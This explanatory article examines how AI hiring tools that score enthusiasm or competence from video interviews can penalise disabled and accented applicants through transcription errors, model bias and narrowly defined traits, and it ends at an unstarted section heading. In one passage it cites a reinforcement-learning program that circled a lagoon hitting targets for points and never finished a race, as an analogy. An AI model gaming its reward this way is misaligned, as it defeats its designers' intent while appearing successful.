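# When AI assessments of enthusiasm and competence measure disability instead

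## How does an AI assessment turn behaviour into a trait score?

AI assessments are software that scores job applicants or employees on personal qualities such as enthusiasm, engagement or competence. They use recorded speech, facial movement, choice of words, questionnaire answers or play in a short computer game. Employers use them mostly at the start of hiring, when there are too many applicants for recruiters to talk to. For some disabled people, and some people with accents, these signals depend more on the person's body, condition or way of speaking than on the quality the score is meant to measure. For example, a stutter lengthens pauses however confident the speaker is. The system can then do well on the measure its makers gave it without measuring what they wanted, which engineers call a specification failure.

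### From a recorded answer to a score

In an automated video interview, an applicant records answers to set questions and software scores them, with no interviewer present. Vendors publish little about their models, so the clearest account of how these systems work comes from researchers who built their own. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues trained models on mock interviews with 1,073 people (*Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, 2021). Booth, Hickman and colleagues built a similar system from recordings of 511 college students (*Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, 2021).

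Suppose an applicant opens a laptop and gets a question that both teams used, "tell me about a recent uncomfortable or difficult work situation". Hickman and colleagues included it to draw out emotional stability, one of the "Big Five" personality traits along with extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. The applicant talks for two minutes about a quarrel over a late delivery and stops several times to find a word.

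Speech recognition software first turns the audio into text. Both teams used IBM's Watson service for this. Later steps treat the transcript, including any errors, as what the applicant said. A program counts the words, calculates the share that are long, and counts how many fall into each of about 70 themed dictionaries. It also counts each word and two-word phrase that appears often enough across all the interviews. If the applicant says "job" five times, the program records a 5 for "job".

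Other programs analyse the audio and video. One measures pitch, loudness, small irregularities in the voice, and the length of voiced and unvoiced stretches. Another estimates how strongly 19 facial movements appear and which way the head points. Each resulting number is a feature, a measured property of the recording that a model can use. Booth and colleagues ended up with roughly 7,900 features per person, of which about 7,500 came from words, 250 from the face and body, and 125 from the voice. The applicant's pauses also affect the voice features, as longer unvoiced stretches and fewer voiced segments per second, but no feature records why the applicant paused.

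Features don't amount to a trait until somebody supplies examples of the right answer. In the sample that got this question, four undergraduate research assistants watched each interview, after an hour or two of training, and rated the person on a ten-item personality inventory. Their combined rating is the label: the human judgement or outcome that a scoring model is trained to reproduce. Hickman and colleagues then fitted a weighted sum,

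score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where each x is a feature and each b a weight. The fitting procedure looks for weights that bring the score close to the label across everyone in the training data, and a penalty shrinks the weights towards zero so that the model does not latch on to chance patterns. Booth and colleagues used a different kind of model, a random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, but its target was also an averaged human rating.

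The formula for emotional stability combines features of the applicant's behaviour with weights based on raters' opinions of other interviewees, so it contains no direct measure of the trait itself. If the raters tended to hear hesitation as nerves, the weights on the pause features will reflect that, and the next applicant who pauses will lose points even though no one has watched the video. The system calculates a score for each trait in the same way. The employer then ranks applicants by score or sets a cut-off, and a person may never review those below it.

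Psychologists call a quality like emotional stability a construct, meaning something a test-maker wants to measure but nobody can observe directly. A proxy is a measurable signal used in its place. In this example, pausing is a proxy for emotional stability, and it has some evidence behind it. Hickman and colleagues cite earlier research in which interviewees who rated themselves as emotionally stable spoke faster and paused less. But that finding is an average across the people studied, and it gives no reason to expect the same link in someone who stutters.

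The label is also a fairly loose proxy. Interviewees' ratings of their own emotional stability correlated at only 0.20 with raters' ratings of them, averaged over three samples; for conscientiousness the figure was 0.09. (A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.) The models' scores correlated with the raters' judgements at about 0.40 on average, which accounts for about 16% of the variation in those ratings. For models trained on self-ratings, the figure was 0.12. Booth and colleagues found a range from 0.03 for agreeableness to 0.47 for extraversion, with 0.43 for "hireability".

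The models that Hickman and colleagues trained on raters' judgements also predicted some academic outcomes and drew on behaviour that seemed relevant to the traits, so their scores are not just noise. But with a correlation of 0.40, other things can still affect an individual's score a lot. The correlation also may not hold for interviews unlike the ones the researchers studied. According to Hickman and colleagues, some vendors train a model on one set of questions and then let each client write new ones.

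### Questionnaires, games and AI interviewers

Some assessments don't use a camera or microphone. In a personality questionnaire, the applicant's answers are the features, and a scoring key converts them into trait scores. A game typically records choices, errors and response times, and converts them into a score for an ability such as reasoning. A stutter doesn't affect either kind of score, but depression may well affect how a person answers questions about mood and energy, and a tremor may slow a player's responses in a timed game.

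Aon, a large consulting firm, sells all three kinds. *In re Aon Consulting* (2024), a complaint by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) to the US Federal Trade Commission, describes a questionnaire called ADEPT-15, a gamified cognitive test called gridChallenge, and a video interview tool called vidAssess-AI, which is based on ADEPT-15. A vendor can therefore score speech on the same set of traits as a questionnaire. The complaint gives one side of a dispute, and ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024) records that Aon calls its assessments "fair".

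Products differ in which signals they score. Fisher Phillips' *AI Hiring Tools Under Attack*, a law firm's summary of the dispute, states that vidAssess-AI identifies positive and negative indicators in each response but does not score visual cues. That tool should therefore not directly mark down an applicant whose face moves little, but it might still mark down one with unusual phrasing.

Commercial AI assessments score traits with everyday names. Fisher Phillips lists positivity, emotional awareness, liveliness, ambition and drive among those the ACLU objects to, and other products commonly score communication and engagement. These traits are constructs, just as "emotional stability" is, although they sound more concrete. An assessment has to infer positivity or drive from behaviour that a camera or microphone can record, such as a smile or the loudness of a voice.

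Newer systems hold a conversation. SHRM's *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, a July 2026 article from the main US association of human resources professionals, describes products that interview by chat, voice or video, including one that asks follow-up questions and rephrases a question that confuses the applicant. One vendor quoted in the article says these systems evaluate every candidate against the same structured rubric. A written rubric can partly replace the labels used in the older design, because it describes a good answer, but somebody still has to decide which observable things count as evidence of "communication". Adoption has been strongest where one campaign draws hundreds or thousands of applicants, such as frontline and campus hiring.

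Similar measurement goes on after hiring. Durbin (2026), in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, reported for the Associated Press that the company is testing headsets in 500 US restaurants that can track when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you". This uses a few words as a proxy for friendliness, a very direct step from signal to trait. Burger King denies that it scores individuals and calls the key words one of many signals about service patterns. Even a restaurant-wide count depends on the software recognising the words.

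### How many employers use them

Nobody has a good count of the employers that score traits this way. The large surveys cover AI in general, or AI anywhere in hiring, and most of the narrower ones come from companies with a commercial interest in the results.

The soundest but least specific figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues. It found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. About 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the 18% with a survey of executives which implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Allen attributes most of the gap to which firms each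 survey samples and how it counts them. Question wording, respondents' knowledge, and pressure on executives to report AI use may add to it. These other causes may matter more than Allen suggests, because weighting by employment raises the Census figure only to 32%.

The most informative source on hiring is probably SHRM's *The State of AI in HR 2026*, which found in December 2025 that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting, mostly for routine work such as reading résumés into a database and scheduling interviews. However, SHRM drew on its own research panel, did not weight the answers, and gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another. Other estimates are much higher. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026) reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions, based on an online poll of 1,000 human resources employees by a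 company in the résumé business. The often-repeated figure of 83% comes from a remark by the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and covers "some form of automated tool".

Three commercial surveys get closer to the question by asking about interviews:

- Mearian (2025), in *Employers are Using AI to Interview You*, reports that 21% of US organisations use generative AI for at least initial interviews. The survey is by TestGorilla, which sells pre-employment tests.
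- HR Tech Feed's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process* (2025) gives 57% of companies using AI in hiring, and 34% of those using it for interviews. That works out at about 19% of all companies. Resume.org, a résumé-building site, ran the survey.
- Resume Genius' *AI Impact on Hiring 2026* has 18% of hiring managers reporting AI-assisted video interviews.

A fifth is a fair guess for the share of companies that use AI in interviews, at least among the kind of US company that answers these polls. The surveys' agreement on that figure may be partly luck, since they put different questions to different kinds of respondent, and an "AI interview" can mean software that asks the questions and leaves a recruiter to judge the answers. The share of companies that use AI to turn interviews into trait scores is unknown.

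Counting the employers that use the technology understates how often applicants meet it, because one large employer can interview thousands of people. In a 2026 survey of 2,950 job seekers by Greenhouse, a maker of hiring software, 63% said an AI had interviewed them, according to Recruiting Headlines' *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026). Yet 70% said no one had clearly told them beforehand that AI would evaluate them. The 63% figure is therefore a little doubtful, because people can't report an evaluation they didn't notice. Disabled applicants can also hardly ask for changes to an assessment they don't know about.

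### Disability and accent

This research defines disability broadly. *Surveilling Suitability* (Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a study of 19 disabled people's views and experiences of AI interviews, includes physical, sensory, cognitive, developmental and mental health impairments. In *Screened Out* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2024), 17 disabled people tried a personality test, cognitive tests and an AI-scored video interview. The participants included autistic and deaf people and people with low vision, brain injuries or limited mobility. A workable definition, looser than those in most statutes, is a lasting condition that changes how someone moves, senses, thinks, feels or communicates. This includes stuttering and depression, diagnosed or not.

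Many of these conditions are invisible, at least during an interview, and many people choose not to mention them. Disclosure can be risky because, as Kameswaran and colleagues note, employers often see disabled people as less productive or as expensive to accommodate. Luria and colleagues found that the assessments may force applicants to reveal a disability they would rather have kept private. But an employer that does not know which applicants are disabled cannot compare their scores with everyone else's.

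An accent affects the score through the same signals as a disability, namely the transcript and the pitch and rhythm of the voice, although it is not itself a disability. When the software transcribes a word incorrectly, the word count changes in the same way whether the error comes from an accent or from the effects of a stroke on speech.

A deaf accent, the pronunciation of a person who learned to speak with little or no hearing, is both an accent and a result of disability. This matters mainly because a deaf applicant can request an accommodation, which is a change to a test or job that lets a disabled person take part on equal terms. A hearing applicant with a regional accent generally cannot, though other anti-discrimination rules may help. Some deaf people sign and do not speak. One vendor in SHRM's article recommends voice-only phone screens for hiring machinists, truck drivers and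 nurses, and an applicant who only signs could not answer the first question without an accommodation.

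## How can a score for competence become a score for disability?

Psychologists and educational testers dealt with scores that measure the wrong thing long before software scored interviews, and most of their vocabulary still applies. Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) defines validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from a score and the actions they base on it. By this definition, no test is valid or invalid in itself. An interview score could be good evidence that someone talks quickly but poor evidence that they are competent, or it could be good evidence of competence for most applicants but not for a few. Messick thought testers have to keep checking for this with data, because a score's meaning can differ between groups.

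### Construct-irrelevant variance

According to Messick, a test can miss its construct by being too narrow or too broad. A test that is too narrow leaves out part of the construct, a problem called construct underrepresentation. For example, an interview that scores competence only on spoken answers misses what a person can do but can't easily describe. A test that is too broad has construct-irrelevant variance, meaning that something other than the construct makes people's scores differ. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge with difficult reading passages, which gives poor readers scores that understate their knowledge. Such variance can also raise scores, as when a pupil already knows the passage or a coach has taught an applicant to smile at the camera.

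Messick held that every assessment has both faults to some degree, so finding a little irrelevant variance isn't enough reason to reject a tool. It matters more whose scores the variance affects. Booth and colleagues call a test inaccurate if an error shifts everyone's score equally, and biased if the error affects one group more than another.

Random error averages out over repeated measurements, but irrelevant variance does not. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain the difference with height. Each reading from a ruler is slightly off, but the average of many readings approaches the person's true height. On dating websites, men and women both exaggerate their height, men more often and by more, so collecting extra profiles never removes the error. A stutter affects an interview score in much the same way. Someone who stutters will probably pause on most of the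 questions, and again in next month's interview, so their scores will be consistent but too low. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, similarly argues that when language models score interviews, consistent scores don't establish that the evidence supports a recommendation.

The testing profession's main rulebook is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association issued in 2014 with the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). It discusses an employment test that leads to different hiring rates between groups. If the groups differ in skills that the job needs, the gap alone does not count against the test. But if the gap arises because the test is affected by a characteristic it isn't meant to measure, the employer can't treat the scores as predicting performance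 comparably for everyone, even if they correlate with job performance. NCME's *President’s Message* (June 2026) described a revision of the *Standards* as on track for public comment in early fall.

The property that such a test lacks is measurement invariance: people who are equal on the construct get the same expected score, whatever group they belong to. If S is the score and C is competence, then for every level of competence c,

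E(S | C = c, disabled) = E(S | C = c, not disabled)

where E means the average over many people or many interviews. Average scores may still differ between groups if competence differs. The difficulty is that nobody can observe C, so nobody can simply pick out pairs of equally competent applicants and compare their scores. An investigator needs some second measure of competence, and that measure may have the same fault.

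In *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025) distinguish the target skills a school test is meant to measure from the access skills people need to show them. They don't discuss employment tests, but the distinction fits a video interview well. The target might be skill in calming an angry customer. To show it, the applicant must also speak in a way the software can transcribe, answer within the time limit and perhaps keep their face in view. Test-makers tend to take access skills for granted because most people have them. When features of a test interact with a person's characteristics in unintended ways, Rodriguez and Thurlow attribute the problem more to the test than to the test-taker.

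### Three routes to a wrong score

Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms attributed to unfair algorithms come from treating a construct, such as competence, as the same thing as its measurement. The two can diverge when the software records a signal, when the model interprets it, or when somebody defines the trait. Each problem needs a different fix, so it helps to know which one has occurred.

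The simplest way is through an error in recording what an applicant said. Suppose a deaf applicant says "I calmed the customer down" and the transcript reads "I came to customer town". The word counts change, and a system that compares the answer with a rubric finds no sign of the skill. Alsayed distinguishes evidence that someone lacks an ability from an answer that fails to demonstrate it, and tested a scoring procedure that could postpone a decision in the second case. The test used synthetic answers, so it is weak evidence about real applicants. A weighted sum of word counts can't make this distinction, because it gives a word that the software missed the same value as a word the applicant never said. Someone who listens to the recording can find this kind of error, and better speech recognition can reduce it.

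In other cases the software records the signal correctly, but the model scores it wrongly. Parkinson's disease can reduce facial movement. The software may accurately register an applicant's still face, and the model may then give a low score for enthusiasm because animated people in the training data got higher ratings. A better camera would not fix this. Jacobs and Wallach hold that a measurement should include all the observable properties related to the construct, and only those. For this applicant, facial movement is largely no longer related to enthusiasm. The score is also too narrow if it ignores the ways the applicant does show enthusiasm, such as by studying the company closely. To discover the mistake, an investigator needs evidence about the applicant's enthusiasm beyond the face.

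The third possibility is that the definition of the trait already assumes a non-disabled person. Suppose a vendor defines "liveliness" as quick speech, visible energy and enjoyment of busy company. An applicant who speaks slowly after a brain injury, or who finds crowds exhausting, then gets a low score that is correct by that definition, with no fault in the sensors or the model. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of height, which people usually define as the distance from foot to head when standing, although sitting height may be more relevant for a wheelchair user. Measuring more precisely does not settle which height a designer needs.

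This kind of failure is the hardest to prove, because whether a source of variance is irrelevant depends on how the tester defines the construct. Messick called the issue "tricky and contentious". Skill at communicating mathematics might well be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but US mathematics teachers had also defined a broader construct, "mathematical power", which includes it. An employer can likewise change what counts as irrelevant by renaming a score. Fluency may be irrelevant to "competence" but relevant to "communication", even though the software, the signals and the rejected applicants are the same. Messick also noted that labels such as "competence" carry value judgements that the measure may not support, and a recruiter will probably react differently to "low liveliness" than to "speaks slowly". The sensible response is to ask whether the job needs the trait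 as defined, which has to be judged from the work rather than the recording.

An applicant who has had a stroke may face all three problems in a single interview. Slurred speech may produce a faulty transcript, weakness on one side of the face may lower an enthusiasm score, and slow answers may count against "liveliness". Correcting the transcript would remove only part of the penalty.

### When the raters make the same mistake

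Human labels can introduce or reinforce any of these errors. A rater who can't follow a deaf accent may mark a good answer as unclear. Another may mistake a still face for boredom, and a third may correctly apply a definition of liveliness that suits only some people. AERA's Standards say that testers should check that judges apply the right criteria, and give the example of handwriting, which should not affect a judgement of an essay's content. Interview raters have a harder job than essay markers, because an essay can be retyped to hide the handwriting, but a voice or face can't be.

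Booth and colleagues consider it very likely that a model will reflect such mistakes in its labels, and the usual technical improvements don't help. Measuring pauses more accurately could even make things worse by letting the model reproduce the raters' dislike of pausing more exactly. Booth and colleagues recommend training raters, using a diverse panel and checking that raters agree. But agreement is weak evidence that the labels are right, because the raters may all mistake a stutter for nerves.

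Good labels aren't sufficient either, because a model can produce a gap that was absent from them. In the mock interviews that Booth and colleagues studied, choosing the top tenth of people by the raters' "hireability" ratings would have selected men and women at equal rates. Using the model's scores instead would have selected men at only 0.70 times the rate of women. Only about 50 people were in that top tenth, so chance may explain some of the difference.

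A language model that scores answers against a written rubric replaces the rater and needs the same scrutiny. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how large the harm can be while the usual statistics look healthy. Suppose an employer's software gives each applicant the score

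S = 0.6C + 0.8e − D

C is competence and e is luck, such as whether the questions happened to suit the applicant. C and e are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. D equals 1 for the 5% of applicants who have a condition that affects the signal, and 0 for everyone else. The affected applicants are as competent as the others, but the software takes one point off their scores.

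For the unaffected applicants, the variance of the score is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and its correlation with competence is 0.60. Including the affected group adds 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 to the variance. The correlation across all applicants is then

0.6 / √1.0475 ≈ 0.586

Few people would worry about a drop from 0.60 to 0.586. In a real study, ordinary sampling error would usually hide it.

Suppose the employer sets the cut-off at about 0.524, which 30% of unaffected applicants pass. An affected applicant has to score 1.524 before the deduction to pass, and only about 6.4% do. The impact ratio, one group's pass rate divided by that of the group with the highest pass rate, is 0.064 / 0.30, or about 0.21. Of the 500 affected applicants in a pool of 10,000, about 32 pass, whereas 150 would have passed without the deduction.

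Each unit of C adds 0.6 to the score, so an affected applicant needs to be 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 standard deviations more competent to make up for the one-point deduction. An affected applicant at about the 95th percentile of competence therefore has the same expected score as an average unaffected applicant, which violates measurement invariance.

A one-point deduction is severe, and it makes the arithmetic easy. Smaller deductions are even harder to see in the correlation and still do considerable damage:

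| Deduction | Correlation of score with competence, all applicants | Affected applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 30.0% | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.599 | 21.9% | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.596 | 15.3% | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.586 | 6.4% | 0.21 |

In the US, a common rule of thumb treats a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as initial evidence of discrimination. Deducting a quarter of a point is enough to push the ratio below 0.8, while changing the correlation by about 0.001.

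The small size of the affected group is only part of the explanation. If the one-point deduction affected half of all applicants, the correlation would still be about 0.54. An investigator who checked only the correlation within the affected group would also miss the problem. That correlation is exactly 0.60, because taking the same amount off every score leaves the applicants' order unchanged. The software ranks disabled applicants against each other as well as it ranks anyone else, but it places nearly all of them too low. Real conditions vary in severity, so real deductions would vary too. That would lower the correlation within the group, which an investigator could detect if the study included enough disabled people and identified them.

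The example also makes the investigator's task easier by assuming that somebody knows C. In practice, a study might compare the software's scores with raters' opinions. Suppose the raters judge competence perfectly except that they make the same deduction, so their rating is L = C − D. The biased score S then correlates with the ratings at about 0.618, while a corrected version of the software, without the deduction, correlates with them at 0.586. Jacobs and Wallach warn of "a false sense of security" when people check one measure against another that nobody has validated properly. Here the check would also lead a company choosing between the two versions to pick the biased one.

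### How this compares with other specification failures in AI

AI researchers face a similar problem. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. If the reward is misspecified, meaning that it omits something the designers wanted, the system may collect a lot of reward without doing what they intended. In a 2016 example, OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game in which boats earned points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

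People often explain such cases with Goodhart's law, which is popularly understood to mean that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. In a straightforward case, an applicant learns to smile because the software rewards it, and smiling becomes weaker evidence of enthusiasm.

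A health-care case is a closer match for the disability problem. Jacobs and Wallach describe a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of software that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but the software predicted future costs of care, because past costs were on record and need was not. Costs depend on access to care as well as on illness, and Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, and Black and white patients with the same predicted costs differed in health. A model that predicted costs perfectly would have had the same flaw, because the error lay in the choice of what to predict.

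In all of these cases, the measure differs from what it is meant to assess, and better performance on the measure doesn't fix that. In the health-care case, cost stood in for need. In an interview tool, a rater's impression may stand in for competence, and a pause for a lack of confidence. In both, people who are equal in the quality being assessed get different scores for a reason unrelated to it, and accuracy figures don't reveal the problem because they are based on the chosen measure.

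The comparison with the boat is more limited. The boat program found the lagoon because it was searching for reward, and more search made such a discovery more likely. In an interview tool, the gap between score and competence can disadvantage an applicant who stutters even if nothing exploits it. Training does optimise the fit to the labels, but a recruiter with a paper checklist that took off a point for each long pause would make the same error. Stricter selection can still make the disparity worse. In the worked example, if the employer keeps the same software but passes only 10% of the unaffected applicants instead of 30%, about 1.1% of the affected group pass and the impact ratio falls from 0.21 to 0.11.

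The idea of specification failure applies less well when a trait's definition includes a non-disabled norm. If a vendor wanted to measure quick, energetic speech and the tool does so, it measures what the vendor intended. The mismatch arises later, when an employer uses "liveliness" as a proxy for doing the job well.

The difference also affects where people should look for errors. A designer can discover a misspecified reward by watching what earns unusually high scores, and a boat going round in circles is easy to notice. An interview tool that penalises disability produces low scores that look like any other low scores. Checking the top-ranked applicants won't reveal these errors, and the employer may never meet the applicants who could show that their scores were wrong.

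## What happens when the software cannot transcribe the speaker?

A faulty transcript is the easiest of these errors to prove. Researchers have checked transcripts against recordings for people who are deaf, who stutter, or who have conditions such as Parkinson's disease, and for people with many different accents. Far fewer have measured how transcription errors affect interview scores, and the most relevant study found less harm than the errors alone would suggest.

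### Counting the errors

The usual measure is the word error rate. Someone lines up the software's transcript with a correct one and counts the words that the software replaced (S), left out (D) and added (I). If the correct transcript has N words,

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The deaf applicant said "I calmed the customer down", and the software transcribed it as "I came to customer town". It replaced three of the five words ("calmed", "the" and "down") and didn't omit or add any, so the word error rate is 3/5, or 60%. Because added words count as errors, a very bad transcript can score above 100%.

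The error rate treats every word as equally important. Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025), in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, give the example of a speaker who asked "how do you spell exercise". One system wrote "how do you feel exercise", an error rate of 20%, and another wrote "how to spell exercise", an error rate of 40%. The first transcript has fewer errors but loses the meaning. How much a transcript will hurt an applicant depends on which words the system gets wrong, so the error rate is only a rough guide.

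### Why some voices produce more errors

Speech recognition software learns from recordings how sounds correspond to words, so it works best on voices like those in the recordings. According to *EvolveCaptions* (2025), developers train most commercial systems on fluent speech from people without disabilities, and deaf speakers' rhythm, articulation and intonation often differ from theirs.

Dysarthria is a group of speech disorders in which a neurological condition, such as cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or a stroke, affects the muscles used for speaking. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) lists imprecise consonants, distorted vowels and a variable pace among the effects of dysarthria. A "t" that sounds like a "d" can turn one word into another.

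Stuttering causes a different kind of error. A person who stutters may repeat a sound or word, stretch a sound, or hit a block, where speech stops for a moment. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, ran 11 openly available systems on 3,430 samples of stuttered interview speech. The two best systems had the least trouble with stretched sounds and the most with repeated phrases and fragments of syllables. One speaker said "I had therapy", repeating the start of the last word several times, and the transcript read "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat". In another transcript, "bureaucratic stuff" became "your bureaucratic self". The software had matched a fragment of sound to a plausible English word, so a recruiter reading the transcript would see an odd answer with no sign of a stutter.

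With stuttered speech, it isn't obvious what the correct transcript is. Toyin and colleagues compared each system's output with two transcripts, one that kept every repetition and one that gave only the words the speaker intended. The lowest error rates were 17.2% against the full transcript and 13.85% against the intended words, but different systems achieved them. The system that was best at preserving repetitions had an error rate of 27.43% on the intended words, about twice the lowest rate. A speech therapist may want the repetitions, but an interview meant to assess what the applicant said needs the intended words. A vendor that picks its software from a single published error rate may therefore pick the wrong system.

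### How large the gap is now

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on Black and white American speakers, as *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) recounts. The average error rate for Black speakers was almost double that for white speakers, according to *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025). The gap remained when speakers said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary and grammar cannot explain all of it. Both research interview systems described earlier relied on IBM's transcription.

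Zhao and colleagues (2024) found a much bigger gap for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. Several systems performed ten times worse for them and got half their words wrong on average, according to a summary in the *Complaint of Discrimination* that a deaf employee filed in 2025. If that was ten times the usual error rate, the rate for hearing speakers would have been about 5%.

An average like that can be far from the result for almost everyone in the group. *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026) reports on deaf people who spoke to Amazon's Alexa in their natural voices. Half had no recognition errors. Two had error rates of 100% and often could not get the device to respond to its wake word, and the others had error rates from 0.61% to 30.91%. Interview answers are longer and less predictable than requests to Alexa, so error rates in interviews would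 probably be higher.

The results for dysarthria are just as uneven. In September 2025, Alsayegh and Masood sent 732 recorded phrases from eight people with dysarthria to eight commercial services. For mild dysarthria, the best service had an error rate of 0.9%, well below the 5% these systems normally achieve on typical speech. For severe dysarthria, every service got more than half the words wrong, and models that combine speech with a large language model did no better than ordinary speech recognition. Each level of severity included only two to four people, so the exact figures could easily shift, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance.

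Training transcription software on the speech of people with conditions that affect speaking can make it much more accurate. A challenge organised by Zheng and colleagues gave teams recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, cerebral palsy or stroke. A standard version of OpenAI's Whisper software had an error rate of 17.82% on speakers whose recordings the teams had not received. The winning team cut that to 8.11% by further training another company's system. However, about three quarters of the test speech came from people with Parkinson's disease, and the winning system's results varied widely even among them.

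A person can also train a system on their own voice. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) describes a man named Paulo whose speech Whisper had transcribed poorly. After the software was trained on 765 of his sentences, its error rate on new ones was 12.4%. A personal model may be very useful at home, but a job applicant has no way to install one in an employer's interview software.

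| Speakers | Software | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild dysarthria | Eight commercial services | 0.9% to 7.6% | Alsayegh and Masood |
| Moderate dysarthria | Same services | 17.7% to 31.6% | Alsayegh and Masood |
| Severe dysarthria | Same services | 51.8% to 68.8% | Alsayegh and Masood |
| People who stutter | Best of 11 open systems | 13.9% (intended words) | Toyin and colleagues |
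| Mixed conditions, mostly Parkinson's disease | Standard Whisper | 17.8% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Same speakers | Best system trained on such speech | 8.1% | Zheng and colleagues |

The studies used different recordings, so the rows from different sources are only loosely comparable. Some of the gains from training may also shrink in an interview, because an applicant's answers are nearly always sentences that were not in the training data. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) grouped 124 new speakers by how well a standard system transcribed them. Extra training cut the error rate in the hardest group from 56% to 16%, but most of the recordings were of sentences already used in training. For new speakers, the software got 2.58% of characters wrong on those sentences and 6.42% wrong on unfamiliar ones.

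Software has improved less at transcribing accented speech. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) tested 16 prominent systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of accented English. The gap between mainstream US English and minority accents did not reliably shrink over time, and for some accents the error rate rose by as much as 65 percentage points from one generation of software to the next. Newer versions can also be worse for disabled speakers. On the recordings that Zheng and colleagues used, a later version of Whisper had an error rate of 22.81%, against 17.82% for its predecessor. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) treats it as an open question whether more data and larger models will remove the remaining gap.

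The best systems now transcribe people with mild speech differences almost as accurately as other speakers, but ordinary software still produces transcripts of people with severe dysarthria, and of some deaf people, that no one could fairly score. An employer who knows only that an applicant is "deaf" or has "had a stroke" can't tell which group the applicant belongs to.

### A score based only on text

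Some vendors say they score only the words. In a public summary, HireVue (2022), a large video interview company that had by then dropped facial analysis, says its tools do not assess the sound or tone of the voice. Rev.ai transcribes the answer, a language model converts the text into numbers, and a statistical model turns the numbers into a score for each competency. HireVue trained the system on more than 125,000 ratings that its interviewers gave to over 30,000 answers.

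A score based only on the transcript can still depend on the applicant's voice, because the voice determines the text. When the software transcribes "therapy" as "the tape, the tape, the repeat", the answer loses a relevant word and gains six irrelevant ones. A model that favours concise, coherent answers would mark the applicant down for rambling. A language model might infer the intended word from the rest of the answer, and some newer models judge the audio directly, but neither approach guarantees a fair score.

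The best evidence that transcription errors may not matter much comes from Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*. They transcribed two sets of mock interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people, once with human transcription and four times with software, then trained scoring models on each kind of transcript. The commercial services were less accurate for some groups in nearly all the comparisons, which covered race, sex and whether English was the speaker's second language. Yet the errors did not lead to meaningful bias in the interview scores. The scores tracked the original ratings about equally well in each group, and the gaps between groups' average scores hardly changed.

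Scoring models combine many features, so a few wrong words in a transcript may make little difference to the score. Suppose an applicant uses ten job-related words in an answer, and the standard deviation of that count across applicants is three. If errors are spread evenly, the software correctly transcribes an average of 9.5 of those words at an error rate of 5% and 9 at a rate of 10%, a difference of one sixth of a standard deviation on one feature among many. At an error rate of 50%, it correctly transcribes only five, which is one and a half standard deviations fewer than at 5%.

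Hickman, Langer and colleagues' study did not include disabled people as a group, some of whom have transcription error rates near the top of that range. It also compared the models' scores with existing ratings, so it could not detect a penalty the raters had already applied. The result is fairly reassuring about moderate errors, but it gives little reason to expect a fair score for someone whose transcript is half wrong.

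Having a recruiter review the interview may not solve the problem if the recruiter also sees the transcript. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) showed 207 people short talks with either accurate subtitles or faulty ones generated by Google Meet. Although the viewers could hear the speaker throughout, faulty subtitles lowered their average rating of him by about half a point on a five-point scale that covered clear pronunciation and apparent knowledge of the topic. The researchers used AI voices to give the same man an American or an Indian accent, and the drop was similar for both. A speaker whose accent causes more transcription errors would therefore be marked down more often.

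### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

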